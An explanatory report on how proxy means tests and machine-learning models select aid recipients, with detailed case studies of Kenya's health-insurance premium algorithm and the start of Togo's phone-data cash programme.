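# Specification and gaming problems when machine learning decides who receives aid

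## How a prediction comes to stand in for poverty

Poverty targeting means choosing which households will receive a benefit when not everyone will. Governments in rich countries mostly choose by income, which employers and tax offices already report. Governments in poorer countries usually have no such records, so many of them use a statistical model to predict who is poor, then pay or charge people according to the prediction. A common model is the proxy means test (PMT), a formula that estimates a household's living standard from traits an official can see or check, such as the roof, the toilet, the number of children and the schooling of the household head. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use a PMT, according to a 2018 source cited in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

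Some newer systems use different data, as when Togo ranked people by their phone records to hand out emergency cash. Kenya uses a PMT to set health insurance premiums, so a family pays too much if its score is too high. Social safety nets of all kinds cover about 2.5 billion people, according to *Social Protection in the Developing World* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). Most PMTs use ordinary linear regression, and governments were using them well before anyone called them machine learning.

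### Why nobody can look up who is poor

*Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) cites earlier work showing that 87.5% of employed people in Indonesia and 79% in Peru have incomes below the income tax threshold. Many people work on small farms, in casual jobs or in undocumented firms, and the state has no record of what they earn. The state could ask them, as India does for some of its assistance, but applicants who know that reporting a low income brings them money have a reason to underreport it.

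*Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs*, by the World Bank economists Grosh and Baker (1995), described problems with testing patients' incomes in Belize and the Dominican Republic. Hospital clerks in Belize put nearly every patient in the same low fee category, using a scale whose thresholds had not changed since 1967. In the Dominican Republic, social workers sometimes questioned patients while a crowd listened and joined in. Grosh and Baker suspected that the unpleasantness and the hours of waiting screened people out as effectively as the questions did.

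Income is an awkward measure of poverty even when people report it honestly. It usually leaves out home-grown crops and the value of living in a house one owns, and it rises and falls with the harvest. Economists therefore tend to prefer consumption, the value of everything a household uses in a period, including what it grows or receives as gifts. People are less inclined to understate their spending than their earnings, and spending varies less from month to month. But measuring consumption takes a long interview, which no government can afford to hold with every household. And if payments depended on the interview, people would have the same reason to understate their consumption as they have to understate their income.

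### Building the test

The alternative is to hold the long interview with only a few thousand households, when nothing is at stake for them, and extrapolate to the rest. Jamaica's 1989 survey, which Grosh and Baker used, covered about 4,000 households. From the answers, an analyst calculates each household's consumption per head, usually as a logarithm. This is the label, the quantity the model learns to predict. The same survey records the easily observed traits, and a regression finds the weights that bring their weighted sum as close as possible to the label across the sample. Hanna and Olken fitted such models with the two governments' own indicators, 82 in Indonesia and 72 in Peru.

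The next job, which is much larger, is to collect the traits from everyone else. Enumerators go door to door, or applicants fill in a form. The formula turns each household's answers into a score, and households that score below the government's cutoff are eligible.

A trait that predicts poverty well is still useless for deciding who receives aid if nobody can check it. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) restricts its predictors to characteristics that an official could plausibly verify, which rules out total income and measures of food insecurity. It also omits ethnicity, tribe, religion and caste, although past proxy means tests have used them.

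The proxy means test (PMT) was in use before it had that name. From 1980, social workers in Chile scored households on fourteen variables using a card called the Ficha CAS. A household got 4 points if it cooked with gas or electricity, 2 if it used coal or paraffin, and none if it burned wood. The social worker added up the points at the end of the visit and could then tell the family whether it qualified. The weights came from an index of socio-economic status, so the first well-known PMT did not predict consumption. Grosh and Baker's 1995 paper set out the approach in general form, tested it on survey data from Jamaica, Bolivia and Peru, and helped make it a standard tool.

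### From need to payment

Between a household's actual need and the money it receives lie five substitutions, and each one loses something.

The survey uses a household's total consumption as a measure of welfare. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) point out that this total may be a poor guide to how the individuals in the household live. From the start, the measure misses a badly fed child in a household above the poverty line.

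Surveyed consumption then stands in for actual consumption. Yamin (2026) notes in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* that the figure depends on how the survey questions are asked, and that a household can be poor in one season and not in the next. In *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2023) built proxy means tests for Malawi and Tanzania and estimated the social cost of giving money to the wrong households, counting mistakes as worse when they harmed poorer households. Errors in surveyed consumption and unstable model weights together accounted for up to half of that cost. They also made the models more likely to misclassify small households as non-poor.

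Next, the prediction replaces the survey figure. Hanna and Olken's models accounted for between 53% and 66% of the variation in the label (their R-squared). Some of the remaining variation comes from taste and circumstance. Banerjee and colleagues describe a family with a bigger house than its income would suggest because it feels obliged to put up relatives. A PMT is likely to do worse in use than those percentages suggest, because they were calculated using traits and consumption from the same survey. Indonesia and Peru update their household data only about every three years, and people move into and out of poverty in between.

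The cutoff turns a score with a wide margin of error into a yes or a no. Programmes normally treat the score as exact. Yamin's simulations with surveys from nine African countries suggest that this is wasteful. With the same predictions and budget ceiling, a rule that allowed for the noise in each prediction reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the usual rule. The usual rule gave the most money to households with the largest predicted shortfalls, and those shortfalls were partly noise. The comparison assumes that payments vary with the predicted shortfall, but most programmes pay every eligible household the same amount.

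Last, an eligible household has to receive its aid. In an Indonesian experiment that Hanna and Olken describe, every village head received a list of the households entitled to subsidised rice. In some villages, chosen at random, the central government also mailed a card to each of those households. The villages with cards received 26% more subsidised rice. Both groups used the same formula, so measuring only the model's accuracy would have missed the difference.

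### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a district has 1,000 households, of which 300 are poor, and a programme has 300 places. The model assigns 180 of those places to poor households.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not poor | 120 | 580 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Exclusion error is the share of poor households that the rule leaves out, which here is 120 of 300, or 40%. Inclusion error is the share of selected households that are not poor, which is also 120 of 300. The two match because there are as many places as poor households, so every poor household left out frees a place for one that is not poor.

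Some authors instead define inclusion error as the share of all non-poor households that receive aid. For the same list of recipients, that gives 120 of 700, or 17%. Hanna and Olken use this definition, and report that reaching 80% of the intended households in Indonesia and Peru means accepting an inclusion error of 22% to 31%. In the district above, the same rates would mean that between 39% and 47% of the recipients were not poor.

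High error rates do not by themselves show that a programme should stop targeting. Grosh and Baker's fullest Jamaican model missed 41% of the poor and sent 34% of the benefits to people who were not poor. They compared two ways of spending J$1 million. Sharing it among everyone gave each person J$73 and lowered an index of poverty severity, which counts deep poverty more heavily, from 0.047 to 0.043. Sharing it among those the model selected gave each person J$286 and lowered the index to 0.033. Hanna and Olken searched for the cutoff that produced the most welfare from a fixed budget. The best programme for Indonesia covered about 19% of the population and missed 58% of its target group. It produced the most welfare because it made larger payments to the households with the lowest scores. That result assumes a fixed budget, but as Hanna and Olken acknowledge, voters may support a bigger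 programme when more of them benefit from it.

### Why the poorest look richer than they are

Regression models systematically overstate the consumption of the poorest households and understate that of the richest.

Write y for a household's true log consumption and m for the average across all households. Least squares chooses its weights so that the errors have no correlation with the predictions. It follows that the covariance between prediction and truth equals the variance of the predictions, which is R-squared times the variance of the truth. If predictions and truth are jointly normal, the average prediction for households whose true value is y is therefore

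m + R² × (y − m).

A model with an R-squared of 1 predicts y exactly. If the R-squared is lower, the predictions tend to lie closer to the mean than the true values do. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, rebuilt Kenya's premium model and found an R-squared of 0.46 for rural households. A household one log point below the mean consumes about 37% as much as a household at the mean. On average, a model with this R-squared places such a household only 0.46 log points below the mean, at about 63%, which overstates its consumption by a factor of 1.7. For a household one log point above the mean, the model predicts on average only about 58% of actual consumption.

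Even a well-fitted model makes this error. Households with a given score have average log consumption equal to that score, so the model is right on average about people with the same kind of roof and number of children, but it is still wrong on average about people at the same depth of poverty.

The harm from this pull toward the middle depends on how the programme uses the score. If it takes the 300 lowest scores out of 1,000, the pull doesn't change who is selected, because the scores stay in the same order. Under the normal model with an R-squared of 0.46, about 186 of those 300 places would go to the 300 poorest households, close to the example above. If the programme instead accepts everyone whose predicted consumption falls below the poverty line, only about 220 households qualify, and about 150 of them are poor. Exclusion error rises to 50% while inclusion error falls to about 32%.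 Predictions for real households are lopsided in the same way. Yamin cites averages of 72% exclusion error and 37% inclusion error for a basic PMT across nine African countries. If the score sets a price, as in Kenya, the pull directly distorts what households are charged.

Grosh and Baker's simplest model, which used only a household's location, is the extreme case. It explained 11% of the variation in Jamaican consumption and classified nobody as poor, because every prediction was above the poverty line. Adding housing traits raised the R-squared to 0.21, but the model still missed 92% of the poor. The normal formula is an idealisation, however, and real consumption data evidently fit it less neatly at the bottom of the distribution. With the poverty line at the 10th percentile, the fullest model selected 18% of the population, whereas the formula implies fewer than 10%.

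### The wrong target and the changed answer

A specification problem is a gap between what a model optimises and what the programme is for. This gap would exist even if every household told the truth. Least squares penalises errors of the same size equally, so an error about a shopkeeper well above the poverty line counts as much as one about a family that cannot afford to eat. Grosh and Baker said that least squares is, strictly speaking, the wrong technique, since minimising squared errors is a different problem from minimising poverty. They kept it because the alternative was cumbersome with many variables and unfamiliar to policymakers.

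When Grosh and Baker refitted the model on only the poorer half of the population, undercoverage (their term for exclusion error) fell from 41% to 13%. They also tested it on only that half, which makes the method look better. The 13% figure still holds if better-off families do not apply, which Grosh and Baker thought likely.

More flexible algorithms do not remove the problem. *Machine Learning Models That Are Commonly Used*, a section of a World Bank handbook on targeting, reviews comparisons on standard household surveys and finds that the gains over ordinary regression are marginal at best. Better and more recent data probably help more. The same review describes an algorithm that did badly on the usual statistical measure of error but was among the best on a measure that gives more weight to reaching the poor. Choosing the better model therefore requires deciding which mistakes are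 worse.

Manipulation is a separate problem, in which a household or an official changes a recorded trait or behaviour to alter the decision. This can be a false report, as when a household hides its television before the enumerator visits, or a real change, as when it decides not to buy one. Banerjee and colleagues cite the tax that England imposed in 1696 on windows, which served as a stand-in for wealth. People responded by building dark houses, and window counts then tracked wealth less well. This illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as an instrument of control.

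In Chile, the scoring on the first Ficha CAS was public and simple, so applicants knew which answers to bribe a social worker to falsify. The version that followed in 1987 moved the scoring to computers, and the government stopped publishing the exact formula. Grosh and Baker were fairly unconcerned about such cheating. When they simulated a quarter of Jamaican households overstating their size, understating their schooling and hiding their radios and motorbikes, the error rates barely changed. But they picked the cheating households at random, so their simulation tells us little about cheating in practice, where the people most likely to misreport are those who expect it to qualify them for aid.

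Secrecy prevents a family from contesting its score, because the family cannot check it. Dietrich and colleagues looked at ten public cash programmes in East Africa that use PMTs. Half gave some information about their targeting method, and only one had published its full weights.

### Fairness between groups

Overall error rates can hide large differences between groups, such as rural and urban households, and equal treatment has more than one definition. One is equal selection rates, where the programme accepts the same share of each group. Another is equal exclusion errors, where a poor household has the same risk of being missed whichever group it belongs to.

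When poverty rates differ between groups, a model can equalise exclusion errors without equalising selection rates. If 500 of the 1,000 households are rural, with 200 of them poor, and 500 are urban, with 100 of them poor, a model that made no errors would give 200 places to rural households and 100 to urban ones. Both groups would have an exclusion error of zero, but their selection rates would be 40% and 20%. Equal selection rates would mean 150 places for each group, which would leave out at least 50 poor rural households even if the model were perfect. The programme could then equalise exclusion errors as well, but only by deliberately excluding 25 poor urban households and giving their places to urban households that are not poor.

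For a programme meant to reach the poor, equal exclusion errors seem a more natural requirement than equal selection rates, but they are much harder to check. Anyone with the list of recipients and a population count can compare selection rates. Measuring exclusion errors requires knowing who is really poor, and the usual evidence for that is the same surveyed consumption used to train the model. If the survey understates what large households consume, the model will overestimate their poverty and favour them, and testing it against the survey will not reveal the error.

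## Kenya: health insurance premiums set by predicted income

Kenya uses a proxy means test (PMT) to set health insurance premiums, whereas most countries use one to distribute money. Since October 2024, the Social Health Authority, which runs public health insurance, has predicted the income of households without a payslip and charged them 2.75% of that prediction. Nearly every prediction error therefore changes a household's premium.

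The Authority replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund (NHIF), which deducted contributions from salaries and let other workers join for a flat KSh 500 a month, a little under US$4. Few of these other workers joined, although they are the majority. The informal economy employs 83% of the workforce, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication. A 2023 law made membership compulsory. According to a judgment published by Kenya Law (2025), employees pay 2.75% of gross salary, and other households pay 2.75% of the income a "means testing tool" assigns them. The minimum is KSh 300 a month, according to Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026).

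### From questionnaire to bill

An applicant fills in an online form, often with help from a community health promoter, one of about 100,000 government volunteers. The questions cover the roof, the walls, the toilet, the source of drinking water, and whether the household owns items such as a radio or a bicycle. A linear regression then predicts the logarithm of the household's consumption per head. There is one regression for urban households and another for rural ones. Both use the same 43 variables but weight them differently, so an extra room may add more to the prediction in Nairobi than in a village. The training data come from a 2021 national survey of about 17,000 households.

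The law bases premiums on household income, but the model predicts consumption per person, and consumption can exceed income. If a family borrows to buy food after a bad harvest, even a perfect prediction of its consumption would lead to a premium on the loan. The prediction is presumably then multiplied by the number of people in the household, which would turn an error of KSh 1,000 per person into one of KSh 5,000 for a family of five.

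The minimum premium of KSh 300 a month is 2.75% of KSh 10,909, so households with lower incomes pay more than 2.75% even if the model predicts their income correctly. A household on KSh 5,000 a month pays 6%. Overestimating that household's income doesn't raise its premium until the prediction passes KSh 10,909. Above that point, the premium rises in proportion to the prediction, and a household pays 5.5% of its actual income if the model predicts twice that income.

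### Rebuilding the formula

The government published the formula in the official gazette in March 2024, but it was in statistical notation and referred to "indicators" without listing them. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told reporters the formula "could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian".

*SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), by Africa Uncensored, is the main account for Kenyan readers of how the list became public. The newsroom worked with Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian, and all three published in May 2026. In August 2025, Africa Uncensored had asked the Authority for the formula, the variables and the weights under Kenya's access-to-information law. The Authority did not acknowledge the request until the reporters complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered it to respond. In November it sent ten pages that named the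 variables and the training survey but left out the weights. The reporters could get the survey from the national statistics bureau, so they could re-estimate the weights.

They fitted separate regressions for rural and urban households, each on 80% of the households, and kept the other 20% for testing. Testing on unused households measures accuracy better because a regression partly fits the quirks of the households it learns from. The R-squared was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones, close to the figures in a working paper with at least one author who had worked on the Authority's early designs.

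Those numbers are respectable next to the ones Yamin calculated for nine other African countries, which range from 0.12 in Ethiopia to 0.50 in Burkina Faso, although the surveys differ, so the comparison is loose. Yamin also tried XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. It did slightly better than ordinary regression in four of the nine countries and slightly worse in five. Kenya's problems therefore probably don't come from a carelessly built model or an old-fashioned algorithm.

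The model's errors show up when the test households are sorted by how poor they really are. Among the poorest, the model estimated consumption about right for 16% and too high for 80%. Among the richest, its estimates were too low for more than 60%. Any such regression pulls predictions toward the mean, but here that shifts part of the cost of health care from rich households to poor ones.

Lighthouse Reports also measured exclusion errors. The model missed 39% of households in the poorest two-fifths and more than half of those in the poorest quarter. Selecting the same number of households at random would have missed 60% and 75%, so the model is better than chance but not accurate enough to rely on for setting a family's premium.

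Exclusion errors matter even in a scheme where everyone pays, because the state covers the premiums of some households that it classes as indigent. According to KEMRI-Wellcome's 2025 policy brief *Who Is Poor?*, a PMT identifies these households. Mzalendo (2026), which monitors Kenya's parliament, cites a report that the government spent KSh 3.56 billion on such premiums in the financial year to March 2026. At the minimum rate, that would cover about 990,000 households for a year. A poor household whose income the model overestimates can miss out on this subsidy and also be charged too high a premium.

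### One household's bill

Africa Uncensored illustrated the calculation with a couple it called Kamau and Wanjiku, who live with two children on a small plot in rural Murang'a County. Their actual income is KSh 11,000 a month. Their answers change the prediction as follows.

| Raises the prediction | KSh | Lowers the prediction | KSh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns home | 3,287 | Concrete floor | 2,338 |
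| Phone | 2,970 | Iron roof | 1,710 |
| Electricity | 2,139 | Family of four | 1,148 |
| Education | 1,667 | Married | 1,118 |
| Infant | 1,339 | Well water | 781 |
| Radio | 1,234 | | |
| Bicycle | 877 | | |
| Lives in Murang'a | 576 | | |
| Owns farm | 422 | | |
| Pit latrine | 168 | | |
| Mud walls | 126 | | |

The increases total KSh 14,805 and the reductions KSh 7,095, for a net increase of KSh 7,710. The final prediction is KSh 18,500, so the starting point must be about KSh 10,800. The article also gives KSh 18,500 as the starting point, which looks like a mistake. The effects were converted to shillings for readers. In a model of log consumption, each trait multiplies the prediction, so the shilling effect of owning a radio depends on everything else the household reports.

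Some of the weights look backwards, such as those that raise the predicted income for mud walls and lower it for a concrete floor. This is because each weight compares a household with others that have a different kind of wall or floor but gave the same answers to the remaining questions. A household with a concrete floor may well be poorer than one with tiles. An applicant could not work out the weights from common sense, and the Authority has not released them.

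The correct premium for this family would be about KSh 303 a month, but the model's prediction results in a premium of about KSh 509, or 4.6% of their income. The family lives on KSh 2,750 per person, well below the rural poverty line of KSh 3,947, while the model predicts KSh 4,625, which is above the line. The harvest had been poor that year, and the form has no question about harvests.

Lighthouse Reports found larger errors among real households in the survey. An elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a drank rainwater and sometimes skipped meals. Their covered toilet, their radio and his year of vocational school helped push their premium to more than 2.5 times the correct amount. In Meru County, a young farmhand lived alone and usually walked four kilometres to work. Her estimated income was nearly double her real one, partly because she had finished high school and her rented home had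 electricity.

### Poor households that do not look poor

The farmhand's case is part of a wider pattern. Lighthouse Reports tested whether the model misses some kinds of poor household more often than others, which studies of PMTs rarely check. The test counted a household as missed if it was below the national poverty line but the model placed it above. The model missed poor households more often if they had electricity, if their head had completed secondary school, if their members were mostly female, or if they lived in better-off counties.

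The explanation is the same in each case. In the survey, households with electricity are less often poor, so the model learns to predict a higher income for them. This adjustment is right on average, but it makes the prediction too high for poor households that have electricity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rural households each consume KSh 3,000 a head and only one has electricity. Typical consumption, also invented, is KSh 8,000 a head among households with electricity and KSh 4,500 among those without. If the other variables account for 40% of the variation within each group, the average prediction for households like these is about KSh 5,400 with electricity and KSh 3,830 without. The poverty line of KSh 3,947 falls between the two, so the model typically identifies the household without electricity as poor and misses the one with it, although they are equally poor.

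Poor households with electricity may be missed more often because they are less poor than other poor households, and so closer to the poverty line, where mistakes are more common. To check this, the reporters ran a second regression that used both a poor household's traits and its actual consumption to predict whether the model would miss it. Several traits were still significant predictors.

Schooling is the hardest of these to judge. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a diploma may indicate what someone could earn, even when their current income is low. Earning potential might be a reasonable measure for a long-term subsidy, but the premium is due this year, when the person's income may still be low.

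Dropping electricity from the model would make it fairer but would also introduce new errors. The model would pull its predictions for the two invented households toward a common average, lowering the prediction for the one with electricity and raising it for the other. Some of the improvement in fairness would come from missing more poor households without electricity, which is the group with more poor households.

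### Which errors the designers accepted

Economists knew about the PMT's weakness at the bottom of the income distribution well before Kenya launched its scheme. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test?*, tested several versions of it on data from nine African countries. The standard version helped filter out people who were not poor, but it also excluded many who were. Methods that focus on the poor, such as quantile regression, generally did better.

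Ordinary regression estimates the average consumption of households with given traits, while quantile regression estimates a chosen point in their distribution, such as the level that a quarter of them fall below. To estimate that level, it penalizes overestimating a household's consumption three times as heavily as underestimating it by the same amount. This lowers predictions, so the model misses fewer poor households.

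In a cash programme, this change sends more money to people who are not poor. In Kenya, it would reduce revenue, because lower predictions mean lower bills for nearly everyone. If the government then increased the 2.75% rate to make up the difference, it would take back much of the relief. A method that mainly lowers predictions across the board is less useful for setting premiums than for choosing recipients. Poor households need a lower bill relative to rich ones, which requires either better information or a rate that rises with income.

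David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design at a consultancy advising the health ministry, told the reporters that the government had faced this choice openly. It could classify poor households correctly and undercharge some rich ones, or classify rich households correctly and overcharge more of the poor. By Khaoya's account, it chose to classify the rich correctly. A rich household that pays too little will never report the mistake, but a poor one that pays too much can appeal.

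It is unclear how this choice entered the model. Least squares treats both kinds of error alike, and the version that the reporters rebuilt from the Authority's description undercharges most of the wealthiest households. The choice may have affected steps that the Authority did not disclose, or officials may have accepted the errors that regression produces. Another source, an engineer who helped build the model, recalled that once the revenue forecasts came in, the government asked directly whether the system could be made to raise more money.

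The argument from appeals also depends on overcharged families appealing and someone correcting the mistake. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay the premium while pregnant. She tried the automated appeal line, which rejected her appeal without giving a reason. Families can also choose not to pay.

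### IDinsight's warning

Shortly before the launch, the Authority had hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to evaluate the model. In an unpublished report obtained by the reporters, IDinsight called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and thought it highly likely to miscalculate what those households owed. It blamed the survey, which predated several economic shocks and included too many middle-income households and very few from what IDinsight called poverty pockets.

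New national data did not exist, so IDinsight recommended limiting the damage by giving people a way to contest their premiums and using a different, two-step model. The first step would sort households into low, middle and high income using logistic regression, which predicts the probability of belonging to a category. Separate models for each tier would then assign households to narrow income bands. Some fixed rules would override the result. A household whose head was retired, a housewife or out of work, for instance, would go straight into the band from KSh 5,000 to 10,000.

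A two-step model first sorts households into income tiers, then predicts each household's income with a regression trained only on its tier. The regression for low-income households pulls its predictions toward their average income, which is much closer to their true incomes than the average for all households is. But if the first step puts a poor family in the middle tier, the second step predicts its income with a model trained on people with more money and cannot correct the mistake.

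IDinsight collected some survey data of its own and gave its final assessment at the end of September 2024, days before the launch. It expected predictions to improve slightly overall and by 7% for low-income households, but would not guarantee that the model was ready.

In Lighthouse Reports' reconstruction, the two-step model put 47% of low-income households in the correct final band, compared with 54% for the original regression. Both versions put nearly half of low-income households in a band that was too high. According to The Elephant, the adjusted system charged KSh 800 or more to some households that should have paid the minimum of KSh 300.

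This is decent evidence that the redesign did not solve the problem, but the test was somewhat unfair to it. IDinsight's main complaint was that the 2021 survey no longer described the country. The reporters tested its model on households from that same survey, so their results would not have shown any gain from fitting 2024 better. IDinsight told the reporters that it had supplied recommendations and new data to reduce overcharging, and that continuously improving the model's overall performance was not part of its assignment.

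Nobody outside the system seems to know which version is running. IDinsight handed over the code in September 2024 and left the Authority and Safaricom, the telecoms company that leads the project's technology consortium, to install it. More than a year later, the Authority described the original regression in its reply to the reporters. After they published, it said it had incorporated technical input from external experts.

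### How fast the survey ages

By December 2026 the training survey was five years old. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used ten years of national surveys from four African countries to measure how such a delay affects accuracy. Inclusion and exclusion errors averaged 42.4% when a proxy means test (PMT) used fresh data, and rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update.

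Income predictions become less accurate as households change, such as when a family sells its motorbike, and as the relationship between traits and poverty changes, such as when phones become cheap enough for poor people to own. Aiken and colleagues call these data decay and model decay, and found that data decay has about three times the effect. Kenya collects new answers when people register, so at first only model decay applies. Its effect is about 0.4 points a year, or roughly 2 points over five years, which is small compared with an exclusion error of 39%. Data decay will also have begun to affect any household that registered in late 2024 and has not updated its answers since.

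On these figures, IDinsight may have put too much weight on the survey's age and too little on the method itself. But a ten-year average is weak evidence about a period with several shocks in a row, and error rates of this kind measure whether a model puts households on the right side of a cutoff, while a premium depends on the predicted amount in shillings. Inflation makes a model trained on 2021 prices understate what households spend today, and a fall in real living standards makes it overstate that spending. Without an adjustment for both, every bill could be wrong in the same direction.

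A retrained model would also have missed Kamau and Wanjiku's bad harvest. In a data blog post on estimating poverty when a survey did not measure it, the World Bank points out that housing, assets and schooling barely change when a shock cuts a household's welfare. A model that relies on them will predict no change, and a more sophisticated algorithm cannot recover information missing from its inputs.

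A study in Burkina Faso suggests that neighbours' choices of who should receive aid may hold up better than a PMT's as circumstances change. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) found that a PMT identified poor households 14% more accurately than community-based targeting at the time of selection, but that community-based targeting later became more accurate. According to *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022), this reversal took only a year, partly because communities gave more weight to traits that predict future poverty. Aiken and colleagues recommend that most programmes update their household data and their model every one to three years.

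### The Authority's defence

The Authority did not answer the reporters' questions before publication, but two days afterwards it issued a long statement, much of which Nairobi Leo printed. The Authority mainly argued that the old system was worse. Under the NHIF, someone with an informal income of KSh 10,000 paid KSh 500, or 5%, while someone with an income of KSh 1 million paid KSh 1,700, or 0.17%.

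This is a fair criticism of the NHIF. Under the new rule, the high earner pays KSh 27,500 if the income is a salary, but that improvement comes from payroll records, not the prediction model. For the person on KSh 10,000, the improvement depends entirely on the model. A correct prediction gives a premium of KSh 300, or 3% of income. If the model predicts more than about KSh 18,200, an overestimate of 82%, the person pays more than under the flat rate that the Authority calls punitive. The errors for both real households described above were larger than that.

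*SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) also reports the Authority's figures on the bills themselves. Of the informal-sector households assessed, 45% owe between KSh 300 and 500 a month and 47% owe between KSh 501 and 850. Most bills are therefore low in absolute terms, but the figures cannot show whether they are correct. A family like Kamau and Wanjiku's could receive a bill of KSh 850, almost three times what it should pay, and still count among the 92% whose low premiums the Authority offers as reassurance. A model that pulls everyone toward the middle would also tend to produce bills bunched like these.

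The Authority also says, more persuasively, that it groups households into bands and charges the lowest rate in each band to allow for overestimates. The reconstruction did not include this step, so actual bills may be lower than its estimates. The pricing bands must be narrower than the published ranges, since people report premiums of KSh 650 and 840. But charging the lowest rate reduces bills for rich and poor alike, so most of the imbalance between them remains. People Daily's *Africa Uncensored demands more answers from SHA After exposé* (2026) reports that the newsrooms said the statement did not refute their findings.

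Part of the hardship the investigation describes may come from the 2.75% rule itself. A health promoter in Nairobi told the reporters that most of the people she registers get a premium of KSh 650, which the article puts at 10% or more of income for those below the poverty line. That percentage implies a household income of KSh 6,500 or less. If the urban poverty line of KSh 7,193 applies per person, a family of four living exactly on it has about KSh 28,800 a month and would owe about KSh 790 if the model predicted its income perfectly. Such a family might be unable to pay, and better prediction would not help it.

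### What the audit could not test

Lighthouse Reports acknowledged that its rebuilt model may differ from the real one if the Authority cleaned the data or adjusted the output without disclosing it. Academics at three universities did review the reconstruction. Lighthouse Reports also acknowledged that trained interviewers collected the answers used in its test, whereas applicants fill in the Authority's form themselves. Applicants who leave out a radio or a bicycle would get lower bills, which might offset some of the overcharging but would reward those who know what to hide. The Authority says it tries to take values from government databases instead.

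The audit also did not compare the model with any alternative. Kenya's experience suggests that local selection has problems too. From 2020 the NHIF ran a subsidy programme for poor households, and in many counties health volunteers and village elders chose the households using paper lists. A KEMRI-Wellcome brief reports that politicians steered places toward supporters and that many families never learned they were members. Of 882,291 enrolled households, only 48% completed the biometric registration. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, the study by Maritim, Mbau and colleagues behind that brief, also records stakeholders' fears that the new model would exclude poor people, be open to manipulation and fail to reflect what communities themselves mean by poverty.

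### The court ruling and after

Two months before the investigation appeared, High Court Justice Bahati Mwamuye held the October 2024 rollout unconstitutional because the government had started before the necessary systems were ready, Gitonga (2026) reported in *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules*. The judge left the scheme running and gave the government 90 days to file a plan, which had to include fair and effective means-testing for people without salaries. Capital FM's *Court rebukes govt over hurried SHIF rollout, demands quarterly progress reports* (2026) adds that the order called for greater transparency and an accessible complaints mechanism. Neither article mentions an order to publish the model's weights, and the transparency failures they describe concern the contract for the computer system.

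In July 2026 President William Ruto announced that the government would abandon means-tested university funding. Senator Boni Khalwale urged him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance and bring back the NHIF (allAfrica, *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn*, 2026). Ruto has not done so, and in late November Africa Check described the means test and the 2.75% rate as still in force.

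Most members are not paying premiums. The Authority's report for the end of March 2026, cited by Africa Check, counted 16.81 million principal members (people registered in their own right, not as dependants), with about 4.2 million in the formal sector and 12.6 million in the informal sector. Only 4.78 million of them were active contributors. If every formal-sector member was paying through an employer, only about 0.6 million informal-sector members, or 5%, were paying. By August the number of active contributors had risen only slightly, to about 5 million, according to Kahenda's *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums*.

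Wrong predictions cannot explain all of this, since few informal workers paid the old flat rate either. The size of the first payment probably matters too. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living in Nairobi, avoided registering until she broke her leg and needed an operation. The model set her premium at KSh 650 a month, and the hospital told her she had to pay KSh 7,800 for a full year. Her friends raised less than half of that. She had the operation a week later, but has not been able to afford the premiums since.

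## Togo: emergency cash allocated from phone records

In November 2020 Togo began using a model to choose who received emergency cash. The model scored applicants from records of their past phone use, and those with low enough scores could get a first payment on their phones immediately. Unlike Kenya's formula, which depends on what households report about their homes, this method didn't involve asking applicants anything about how they lived.

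Togo is a West African country of about 8 million people, more than half of whom live below the international poverty line. When the government imposed a lockdown in spring 2020, it had no list of poor households. The last census, in 2011, had not asked about wealth, and later surveys had covered only a small fraction of households. The government did have a voter registry, updated in late 2019, that listed each voter's home area and occupation. From April 2020 its Novissi programme ("solidarity" in Ewé) used the registry to pay informal workers around the capital, Lomé. About 510,000 people received US$20 to 22.50 a month for three months.

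Choosing recipients by occupation made sense for replacing lost earnings in the city. But Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, found that in the poorest rural areas the same rule would have missed 78% of the people most in need, which is worse than drawing names at random. They designed the replacement with the government and GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, so most of the evidence on Novissi comes from people who helped build it. For the rural phase, the government told them to find the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons (its smallest administrative areas), and then the poorest people in those cantons.

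### Choosing the areas from satellite images

Nobody had surveyed enough households to rank every canton, so the researchers used public estimates of relative wealth for each 2.4 by 2.4 kilometre square in Togo. An earlier project had produced these estimates by training a model on satellite images and on household surveys from neighbouring countries to learn which visible features tend to go with wealth. The researchers averaged the estimates in each canton, giving more weight to squares with more people, and the 100 cantons with the lowest averages became eligible.

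As a check, they compared these averages with consumption in a 2018–19 national survey and found a correlation of 0.57. If both measures followed a normal distribution, that correlation would mean that only about half of the 100 poorest cantons made the list. The map was probably better than that, because the survey interviewed about 16 households per canton on average, which makes its figures noisy.

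Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, used phone and satellite data to rank 13,985 small divisions of Sri Lanka by poverty, then counted how many of the poorest quarter the ranking would have selected. Their best models selected 83% of these divisions, compared with 45% for a ranking by brightness at night. When they trained a model on eight provinces and tested it on the ninth, the share ranged from 94% in Western Province to 46% in Northern Province. Testing on a province left out of training is closer to Togo's situation, since the satellite model used there was trained on other countries' surveys.

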